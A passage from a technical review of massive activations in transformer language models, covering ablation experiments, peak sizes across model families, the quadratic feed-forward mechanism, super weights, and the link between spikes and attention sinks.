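| Little change | GPT-2 (30.4 to 30.6), Phi-2 (64.4 to 64.3), OPT-6.7B (11.0 to 11.0), Falcon-2-11B (4.9 to 5.3), Gemma-2-9B (6.4 to 7.1), Gemma-3-1B (9.8 to 10.2), Gemma-3-12B (5.5 to 5.5), Phi-4 (6.1 to 6.2) |
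| 10 to 25 times higher | Falcon-7B (10.9 to 110), Gemma-2-2B (8.1 to 102), Gemma-3-4B (6.9 to 172) |
| Over 600 times higher | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B |

For some models in the top row, perplexity rose more on books, by 20 percent in Falcon-2-11B and 27 percent in Gemma-3-1B. Even so, all eight models were affected far less than LLaMA2-7B. Setting the values to their means again made little difference. The results therefore fit the view that massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but they contradict the claim that models always need these activations.

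The size of massive activations is a poor predictor of how much a model depends on them. Those in the Gemma-3 models exceed the limit of the 16-bit format float16, about 65,500, yet removing them barely affects Gemma-3-12B, while LLaMA2-7B fails without values of about 2,600. The effect also varies within a model family, as removal harms Gemma-3-4B far more than the smaller and larger Gemma-3 models.

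Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would fail. The strongest hint was how the values changed across layers. Models whose values rise quickly, stay level and then fall quickly tended to be hurt most, while Falcon-2-11B, whose values grow in several steps, was hardly affected. This may be because the experiment intervened only once, so if later layers add more of the same values, they could repair much of the damage. Gemma-7B doesn't fit the pattern, since it fails badly but has its largest values in the last layer.

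Hybrid models combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation because it keeps a summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that large values peak just before each ordinary attention layer and can fade in between. When they deleted the four largest values at each peak in six hybrids, average accuracy fell by 22 to 64 percent of its original level. These models differ from those Owen and colleagues tested, so the comparison can't show that deleting values repeatedly was responsible for the drop.

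Sun and colleagues left the start-of-text token out of their main experiments. Adding it made little difference to the LLaMA2 models, but Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only when the token was present, and all three predicted text much worse without it. In Gemma-2-9B, omitting the token raised perplexity from 6.4 to 123, while keeping it and zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity only to 7.1, so that model must need the token for some reason other than the massive activations.

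A model that depends on massive activations after training might have learned to manage without them if trained differently. Owen and colleagues tested two changes in one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style models: replacing normalization with a smooth squashing function, and adding a rule that keeps the weights' variance near a target. Together, the changes cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 45, while average accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed at 50.3 percent. The weight rule alone raised accuracy to 52.5 percent and cut the largest activation to 235, but its largest values still counted as massive because the median had also fallen, from 0.8 to 0.2.

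### How large they are in recent models

The most extensive measurements come from Chen, Tian and colleagues, who examined 27 released versions of open models from eight families. They ran each one on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, and recorded the largest activation anywhere in the network. Of the 24 versions in their main comparison, 20 had activations that met the definition of massive. The largest value was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24.

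| Model | Type | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B-it | dense | 696,320 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | dense | 30,848 |
| Qwen3-32B | dense | 35,328 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | dense | about 1,850 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | mixture of experts | 132 |

Larger models usually had larger peaks than smaller models of the same family, but differences between families were far greater. Newer generations sometimes had larger peaks and sometimes smaller ones. Peaks rose from Gemma2 to Gemma3. In Qwen models, they rose from version 2.5 to version 3, then fell sharply in version 3.5, where they ranged from the hundreds to the low thousands. Peaks also grew during training. Ling-mini's rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

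Three of the four models that didn't meet the definition are Qwen3.5 models with modest peak values of 122, 132 and 956. All three peaks exceed 100, so these models fail only on the ratio to the median.

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has a peak of 7,968 but fails because Chen, Tian and colleagues compare the peak with the median of the same token's row. That median is 13.9, so the ratio is only about 570. Sun and colleagues' definition uses the median of the whole hidden state. About 90 percent of the model's activations are below 1.4, so under that definition the ratio would be above 5,000 and the model would pass. Chen, Tian and colleagues describe its large activations as relatively dense, but if the other 1,535 entries in the row are roughly Gaussian, the peak still accounts for about 99 percent of the row's squared length.

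The count of 20 is also somewhat uncertain. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B both passed, although their published peaks are only 59 and about 740 times the median of their rows. They may have qualified through a different token, since a model passes if any token in any layer qualifies. GPT-OSS-20B also passed, and the survey reports values of 43,008 for it. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS had no massive activations, possibly because the two groups tested different versions or inputs.

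The two mixture-of-experts models in the table have peaks 23 and 14 times lower than dense models of similar size from the same generation. Chen, Tian and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the experts are the cause, because they compared finished models whose training data or recipe may also differ. The comparison also includes only two pairs. Between the dense models Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B, the peak fell by a factor of 19, so other design changes can matter as much. Mixture-of-experts models can also have large peaks, as Mixtral and GPT-OSS-20B do.

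Gated attention plausibly explains the low values in Qwen3.5, whose ordinary attention layers use it. Su and colleagues trained hybrids from scratch and changed only the gates, so their evidence is stronger than a comparison of released models. Gating the ordinary attention layers greatly reduced the large values, though small peaks remained in the same layers. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest value in a one-billion-parameter Qwen model was 17,536 without gated attention and 378 with it.

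### Length and concentration

A spike token's row is unusual because it is far longer than other rows and nearly all of its length comes from a few coordinates. The row with the two average values from LLaMA2-7B has a length of about 2,970, compared with about 19 for an ordinary row with a median magnitude of 0.2. The largest entry in the spike token's row is 86 percent of that row's length.

Rotation removes the concentration but not the length. Engineers often use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. If a row x has two large entries, a and b, and the rest are negligible, every entry of the rotated row is

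$$(Hx)_j \approx \frac{\pm a \pm b}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With the LLaMA2-7B values and d = 4,096, half of the rotated entries have a magnitude of about 64 and the other half about 16. The largest entry is 40 times smaller than before, and no entry meets the definition of a massive activation. The rotation keeps the row's length the same but spreads it from two coordinates to all 4,096.

RMSNorm, by contrast, gives every row the same length but leaves the proportions within the row unchanged, apart from any learned gains.

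| Row | Length | Largest entry | Largest entry ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike token | 2,970 | 2,557 | 0.86 |
| After rotation | 2,970 | 64 | 0.02 |
| After RMSNorm | 64 | 55 | 0.86 |
| After both | 64 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary token, for comparison | 19 | about 1.1 | 0.06 |

After rotation, the spike token's values are more even in magnitude across dimensions than an ordinary token's. *SpinQuant* (2024) shows this in LLaMA2-7B. In several layers, the first token has large values in a few dimensions before rotation and raised values in every dimension afterwards.

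A Hadamard rotation can't always flatten a row. Each rotated entry is at most the sum of the original magnitudes divided by √d, so the largest entry is certain to shrink if it exceeds that limit. In a row of 4,096 entries, the limit is 64 times the average magnitude. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) states a similar condition and reports that, in Llama3 and Qwen3 models, rotation reduced outliers even on tokens that didn't satisfy it. But a very large value still leaves large entries after rotation. Spreading a value of 696,320 evenly over the 5,376 dimensions of Gemma3-27B would leave about 9,500 in each. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) observes that flattening massive outliers well would take more dimensions than the model has.

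The type of rotation matters too. A random rotation turns a concentrated row into a roughly Gaussian one. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the largest entry would be close to 180, compared with 64 after a Hadamard rotation. *DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) compared the two rotations on normalized rows, which all have the same length. Both reduced 4-bit rounding error about equally for ordinary tokens. For spike tokens, the random rotation increased the error and the Hadamard rotation reduced it only slightly. A normalized spike row is easy to round before rotation because almost all of its entries are close to zero.

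A rotated model makes the same predictions as the original, so a spike token's function can't depend on its length being concentrated in one or two coordinates. Zeroing dimensions 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B is equivalent to removing two directions that are spread across all the coordinates in a rotated copy. A scan of the rotated copy for large entries might find nothing remarkable, even though removing those directions would make it fail in the same way as the original. Training can also produce a token vector that is long without being concentrated in a few coordinates, as in the model by Kaul and colleagues whose first token had large entries throughout its row.

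Unlike rotation, gated attention reduces a row's length as well as its largest entry. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that the longest row and the largest entry in the one-billion-parameter Qwen model were both more than ten times smaller with the gate.

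## How one layer produces a massive activation

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's row looks ordinary when it enters the second layer and contains values above 1,000 when it leaves. The jump comes from the layer's feed-forward block, which greatly amplifies one direction of its input. Attention turns the row towards that direction beforehand.

### Why the first token, and sometimes a period

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to. In every head, softmax therefore gives it a weight of exactly 1 on itself, whatever its query and key are. The head's output is the token's own value vector, so the whole attention block reduces to

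$$\mathrm{Attn}(x_1) = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, x_1 = W_{VO}\,x_1,$$

where $x_1$ is the normalized row, $W_V^{(h)}$ computes the value vector in head h, and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps it back to d dimensions. The first token of every text passes through this same fixed matrix.

No other token can influence the first one, so its row at any layer depends only on which vocabulary entry it is. LLaMA2-7B has 32,000 entries, few enough to test them all. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every entry in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of each vocabulary developed massive activations in first position, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Most of the tokens that did not develop them in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings had stayed close to their initial values, probably because training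 seldom updated them.

The researchers conclude that the fixed matrix maps nearly all of these tokens towards one direction, the trigger direction. The equation explains why the rest of the text makes no difference, but not why different tokens end up pointing the same way. That requires the matrix to strongly favor one direction, a property the model must have learned during training.

Periods and newlines in the middle of a text can develop massive activations in the same way as the first token. In the early layers, their embeddings nearly line up with RMSNorm's learned gains, so the gains multiply their largest entries by large numbers and their normalized rows are unusually long. A token's attention score with itself grows with the square of its row's length, while its scores with other tokens grow only in proportion to that length. If the score with itself is positive, the token can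 attend mostly to itself in several heads. The first token's fixed matrix then applies approximately to the period or newline too. This does not explain why, in LLaMA2-7B, usually only the first period or newline develops massive activations.

In some models, being the first token isn't enough to produce massive activations. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) show an example from Mistral-7B in which the first period has massive activations and the first token has none. When they put the start-of-text token at the beginning, it developed massive activations and the period lost them. When they inserted it after the period instead, both tokens had them. So a delimiter's massive activations can depend on what comes before it. This fits the idea that a delimiter needs to attend mostly to itself to develop them, since an earlier token that draws its attention would prevent that.

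### Quadratic amplification

A gated feed-forward block computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU returns almost z itself when z is large and positive, and almost zero when z is large and negative. The vector inside the outer brackets has 11,008 entries in LLaMA2-7B, and each entry is the value of one hidden unit.

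Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for row i of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. If SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged, hidden unit i has the value $(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)$, a product of two linear functions of the same row. The output in dimension k adds up these products, using weights $w_{ki}$ from $W_{\text{down}}$:

$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x) = x^\top U_k\,x, \qquad U_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top.$$

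This is a quadratic form. Replacing $U_k$ with its symmetric part, $S_k = (U_k+U_k^\top)/2$, doesn't change its value. A symmetric matrix has d eigenvectors $s_m$ at right angles to each other, which we can take to have length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$. In these terms,

$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot x)^2.$$

Each output dimension has its own set of eigenvalues. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no standout eigenvalue for ordinary dimensions. For the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue was orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Call it λ and its eigenvector s. After normalization, x has length $\sqrt d$ (with the gains folded into the matrices), so

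$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the row and the trigger direction s. (The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

The large eigenvalue comes from a few hidden units whose gate and up rows point in almost the same direction. Such a unit computes roughly the square of one number, whereas an ordinary unit multiplies two different numbers. The down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ then multiplies that square by unusually large weights in a few dimensions.

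As an invented example, suppose d = 4,096 and λ = 0.5. The cosine between the trigger direction and a random row has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016.

| Cosine with the trigger direction | Standard deviations from zero, for a random row | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 0.22 | 14 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 1,659 |

A random row would have to be 14 standard deviations from the average to produce an output of 100, which essentially never happens. Real rows aren't random, but nearly all of them have a negligible component along the trigger direction. The jump is sudden because earlier blocks can turn a row towards the trigger direction without making it longer. If they raise its cosine with that direction from 0.1 to 0.9 and its length stays the same, the output increases 81-fold.

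The dimensions with massive activations also share almost the same trigger direction, so they respond to the same tokens. Their outputs share the factor $d\cos^2\theta$, so the ratio of the outputs equals the ratio of their eigenvalues. The average values of 2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B would correspond to eigenvalues in the ratio 1.7 to −1. A 2.7 percent change in the cosine changes both values by about 5.5 percent, the variation Sun, Chen and colleagues measured between texts.

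### Injection, persistence and cancellation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a block that adds massive activations a step-up block and one that removes them a step-down block. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so the feed-forward blocks have even numbers.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 (layer 2) | 62 (layer 31) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 (layer 7) | 70 and 72 (layers 35 and 36) |

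The blocks in between typically change the affected dimensions by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, so the residual stream carries the values forward almost unchanged. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that when residual connections were removed from smaller networks, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not spread to later ones.

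In LLaMA2-7B, the step-down block uses the same quadratic mechanism with the opposite sign. This is possible because a spike token's normalized row is nearly constant, so a late block can respond to one fixed direction and subtract a fixed set of values. Other models can cancel the values differently. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the step-down block is an attention block, block 79 of 80.

The model probably cancels the massive activations because it still has to predict the second token from the first token's row. If they remained, the final RMSNorm would shrink all the other entries in that row to nearly zero just before the model computed the next-token scores.

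### Other accounts of the cause

Different papers attribute massive activations to a normalization layer, one input dimension, a few rows of weights, or a single weight. These are mostly successive steps in the same calculation.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces the jump in activation size in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, which it calls the massive emergence layer. In that layer, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block gave the first token's row a much larger norm than the others, because the token's large entries fell in dimensions with large gains. With only this RMSNorm removed, massive activations still appeared but were much smaller. With only the feed-forward block removed, they appeared in the middle layers and then faded.

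A quadratic amplifier would produce the first result, since halving its input cuts its output to a quarter. Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't list normalization as a separate cause of the jump because they fold the normalization gains into the next matrices, which makes the gains part of their trigger direction. The second result is harder to explain with a single layer, because it implies that other blocks can also create large values, at least for a while.

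Mao and colleagues focus on the input to the feed-forward block. In the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B, dimension 894 of the first token's normalized row had a value of 8.8, while no other entry exceeded 2 in magnitude. They call this dimension the massive activation gating channel. To test its role, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest entry of each into dimension 894. The output then had massive activations, which reached about 400 when the random values had the heaviest tails. Moving the entry into dimension 0 or 1742 did not produce massive activations. They identified a gating channel in each of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, always in an early layer but in a different dimension in each model.

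A gating channel amounts to a trigger direction that lies mostly along one coordinate. Mao and colleagues dispute the assumption that SiLU barely changes its input. They compared the vector of gate values for first tokens before and after SiLU. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1.

| Model | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
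| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

By this measure, the assumption holds approximately only for LLaMA2-7B. But the measure covers all hidden units, and only a few are needed to produce a massive activation. If those few have large positive gate inputs, SiLU passes these inputs on almost unchanged, even while it suppresses thousands of others. Mao and colleagues' own theory also gives a quadratic response. They prove that as the value x in the gating channel grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. Only hidden units with positive gate weights for that channel contribute to this vector.

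The two theories make different predictions about sign. An exact quadratic form gives the same output for x and −x. The massive activations remained when Mao and colleagues set the first token's value in dimension 894 to 25, but disappeared when they set it to −25. The block therefore responds to only one end of the trigger direction, as the one-sided theory predicts.

The same experiment weakens the claim that a single channel controls both massive activations and the attention pattern. Normally, the first token received 89 percent of the attention in the next layer. That share stayed about the same when dimension 894 was set to any value down to −2.5, including zero, where the dimension contributes nothing to the block. It fell to about 46 percent only at −7.5 and below. Either other dimensions also help to trigger massive activations, or the attention pattern can persist without massive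 activations.

Oh and colleagues found that the extreme values appear in the feed-forward block's hidden units before they reach the residual stream. They ran the start-of-text token through each model and selected the five hidden units with the largest values. They call the rows of the gate and up matrices that compute these units "massive weights". In Llama-3-8B, these rows contain about 41,000 numbers, or 0.0005 percent of the parameters. They then set either these rows or all the other rows in the same two matrices to zero. The table gives average perplexity on three datasets, followed by average accuracy on five tasks.

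| Model | Layer | Intact | Massive weights zeroed | All other rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | 8.2, 73.0% | 123, 39.4% | 21, 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 5.4, 80.1% | 7,707, 38.9% | 6.9, 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 3.6, 81.3% | 1,135, 38.1% | 5.8, 76.4% |

The experiment changed only one feed-forward block, so it shows that producing the massive activations matters more than everything else that block does. It doesn't establish Oh and colleagues' broader inference that pre-training concentrates mainly on the massive weights. Even the narrower conclusion doesn't hold for Gemma-2 models, which showed no noticeable loss when the researchers zeroed both matrices completely. These models normalize each block's output as well as its input, which limits how much a single block can add.

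The final step is the down-projection. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the effect to a single weight in this step. In the original Llama-7B, this "super weight" connects hidden unit 7003 to dimension 3968 in the third layer. Setting it to zero reduced the massive activation by 75 percent, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211, and cut average accuracy from 70 to 35 percent. Zeroing 7,000 other large weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one point.

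The smaller massive activation explains only part of the damage from removing the super weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation to its original value, the model regained only 42 percent of the lost accuracy, reaching about 50 percent. The weight acts on every token, so removing it may also affect tokens that have no massive activations.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five, and 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. This second test can't establish their conclusion that the phenomenon isn't universal, because a super weight need not be among the largest weights. Yu and colleagues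 find super weights by looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down-projection.

The clearest evidence that these papers describe one mechanism comes from LLaMA2-7B. Yu and colleagues' super weight is in the second layer and connects hidden unit 7890 to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations. Mao and colleagues independently identified unit 7890 as one of two units that dominate the same layer's output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified this layer as the step-up block.

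Mixture-of-experts models follow a similar pattern. Oh and colleagues found that when Mixtral-8x7B processes the start-of-text token, the router in the layer with massive weights strongly favors one expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* traces massive activations to extreme down-projection outputs in a few experts. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text.

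The papers agree less on whether a single layer is always responsible. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* places the jump at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, matching the step-up block in the table, but at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Oh and colleagues found it at layer 2 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. This difference may come from how the layer is defined, because the first paper reports that the spike token's normalized row keeps growing after the emergence layer in Llama-3.1. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found that nine weights, spread between layers 1 and 12, were linked to the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts they tested. Gated feed-forward blocks aren't essential either, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues also saw massive activations in models they trained with ungated ones.

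### When the values appear in training

None of these mechanisms exists in a newly initialized model. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* tracked the max-to-median ratio in each layer of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, over 143,000 training steps. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest.

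In the middle layers, the ratio of the largest values to the median usually rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and was still rising when training ended. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it typically peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. It could have declined because the largest values shrank, the median grew, or both.

The paper fits both patterns with a single formula for the ratio at training step t,

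$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda\tau}\log\tau + K, \qquad \tau = \gamma t + t_0,$$

where λ is now a decay rate. When λ is close to zero, the curve is almost purely logarithmic, and a larger λ produces an early peak. With five parameters chosen separately for each layer, the formula explained 98.4 percent of the variation on average over 188 layers. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the curves are smooth and the layers aren't independent. Once an early block adds a massive activation, every middle layer inherits it, so their curves should look alike.

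The researchers also tried to predict the parameters from a model's architecture, including its depth, width and number of attention heads. On held-out layers, their best method explained 85 percent of the variation in K, the level at which the ratio eventually settles, but only about 6 percent of the variation in γ, which largely determines when the ratio peaks. All the layers came from one model family, so even the prediction of K may not carry over to other designs. Pythia's feed-forward blocks are also ungated, so the curves can't show when a gated model develops its trigger direction.

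## Attention sinks, and what massive activations are for

Once a token has massive activations, many attention heads in the following layers put much of their weight on it. Xiao and colleagues named such a token an attention sink in 2023, when they were trying to run models on endless streams of text while storing only recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts their finding that perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens were no longer stored, and that keeping four of them returned it to its earlier level.

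Sinks can absorb a large share of a model's attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention, averaged over layers, and 83 percent in one layer.

The usual measure of attention sinks starts with a sink score, the average attention weight that a head gives to one token from all T positions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* counts a head as a sink head if its score for the first token is at least 0.3, and calls the share of such heads in a layer the sink rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report a similar quantity, the sink ratio, for whole models.

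### From a spike to a fixed key

RMSNorm turns the average spike token of LLaMA2-7B into a row with 55 in one dimension, −32 in another and almost nothing elsewhere, as calculated earlier. A head computes the token's key by multiplying this row by its key matrix $W_K$. Only two columns of the matrix matter, here called $w_a$ and $w_b$:

$$k_{\text{sink}} = W_K\,\tilde{x} \approx 55\,w_a - 32\,w_b.$$

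This leaves out the rotation that Llama-style models apply to encode a token's position. The two numbers hardly change from one text to another, so each head gets nearly the same key every time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions. They also found that the rows of different spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B differed before the block that adds the massive activations, but had a cosine similarity close to 1 after it.

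How large must a spike be to have this effect? Suppose each row is the sum of a constant part of length c and a token-specific part of length 19, the length of an ordinary row in LLaMA2-7B. If all these parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine between two such rows is

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + 19^2}.$$

That is 0.53 for c = 20, 0.97 for c = 100, 0.999 for c = 500, and 0.99996 for the actual length, 2,970. A fixed key therefore requires the constant part to outweigh the rest, but not values in the thousands.

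A fixed key becomes a sink in heads whose queries mostly match it better than they match ordinary keys. Suppose a query attends over 4,096 tokens, and all except the sink have the same score. If the sink leads by 5, it gets 3.5 percent of the weight, and if it leads by 10, it gets 84 percent. If the sink still leads the ordinary tokens by 10 but one relevant token scores 3 higher than the sink, that token gets 94 percent and the sink drops to 5 percent. The sink acts as a default that a good match can override. In heads that are not sink heads, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found queries about as close to the ordinary keys as to the sink's key, so the sink has no lead.

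The sink's value vector is nearly fixed too, and several groups have found that it is unusually short. A head that puts 90 percent of its attention on a value close to zero adds about a tenth of what it would otherwise add to the residual stream. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the purpose of the pattern is to keep the head's output small. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when it has nothing useful to add, but it adds almost nothing if most of that weight is on the sink.

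### Removing the spike from a trained model

If sinks depend on this route, they should disappear when the spike does. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* tested this in LLaMA3-8B by deleting the output of the first layer's feed-forward block for the start-of-text token only. The token's row then stayed within twice the length of the other rows, and the sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to 0 at every depth. The paper reports similar effects in other models, but describes sinks across the whole group only as reduced.

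The order of events fits as well. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layer where the first token's activations jump most with the layer where attention to that token jumps most. The jump in activations came two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. During the training of two Pythia models, first-token activation vectors with large norms and attention sinks both appeared at around step 1,000.

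The length of the first token's row and the sink rate are less tightly linked from layer to layer. Across models, changes in the two had an average correlation of 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

The LLaMA3-8B experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the spike's size. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that such interventions change a row's direction as well as its length. Attention reads a normalized copy of the row, so only the change in direction can affect the next block. The intervention deprived the heads of a vector they normally receive, which this model uses the spike to produce.

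### Training models without large spikes

Deleting a spike from a trained model shows whether that model's heads rely on it. It doesn't show whether sinks need spikes in general, because training fitted the heads' key and query matrices to one particular vector, and the deletion removes that vector without retraining them. Answering the general question requires making spikes difficult to form from the start of training and checking whether sinks still form.

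Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, which they trained on 100 billion tokens. Each row of the table corresponds to one change to the standard recipe.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
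| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

An extra RMSNorm on a block's output limits how much the block can add at once, which makes a spike hard to produce. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a squashing function applied to each entry separately, $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$. One large entry then can't shrink the others, so a spike no longer yields a nearly constant vector. In both cases the spikes shrank by a factor of 7 or more, while the sinks stayed or became more common. The version with a largest activation of 92 is the clearest example of sinks without massive activations,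 because 92 is below the usual minimum of 100 for a massive activation, while 520 and 153 are above it. Attention in the DynamicTanh model still concentrated on the first token, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute to "alternative strategies" that don't depend on magnitude.

The last row shows the reverse, a huge spike with few sinks. To produce it, the researchers computed the training loss only at positions with at least 1,024 tokens of context. When the range extended to 5,120 tokens, the spike was 42,365 and the sink ratio was 8 percent. When the loss also included positions with short contexts, the sink ratio stayed between 42 and 46 percent, whether the maximum length was 256 or 4,096. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads make short-range predictions. They observed that sink heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, apart from the sink itself. The sink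 takes the attention weight that would otherwise go to distant tokens.

Small heads reduced both sinks and spikes. A head with only 8 dimensions has little room to separate the sink's key from all the others. Cutting the number of heads from 32 to 8 had a much smaller effect, lowering the sink ratio only to 37.1 percent.

These results are consistent with the experiment on LLaMA3-8B. A standard model uses its spike to build its sinks, but a model that can't easily form a spike learns to build them another way.

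The evidence conflicts on whether DynamicTanh harms performance. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that it raised the loss of two-billion-parameter models by 0.259, equivalent to 30 percent higher perplexity, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no degradation. A likely reason is the learning rate. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but their DynamicTanh model diverged at every rate they tried except the lowest, 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models at a base rate of 0.0003, at which both designs may train well.

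### Gates and learned biases

If a sink is a head's way of contributing nothing, a head with a more direct way to do so should not need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned gate:

$$y_t' = y_t \odot \sigma(W_\theta\,\tilde{x}_t),$$

where $\tilde{x}_t$ is the normalized row of the token that is gathering information and σ is the sigmoid function, which returns values between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 switches the head off for that token. They trained versions of the 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each. The activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

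| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per dimension of each head | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values, before averaging | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Learned constant | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
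| Per dimension, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row is good evidence that sinks let heads do nothing. The gate in that row has the same inputs as the most effective one but can never fall below 0.5, so it can't switch a head off, and the sink stayed almost as strong as without a gate. The gate still improved perplexity, so part of the benefit of gating is unrelated to sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute that part to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between two matrices that would otherwise act as a single matrix.

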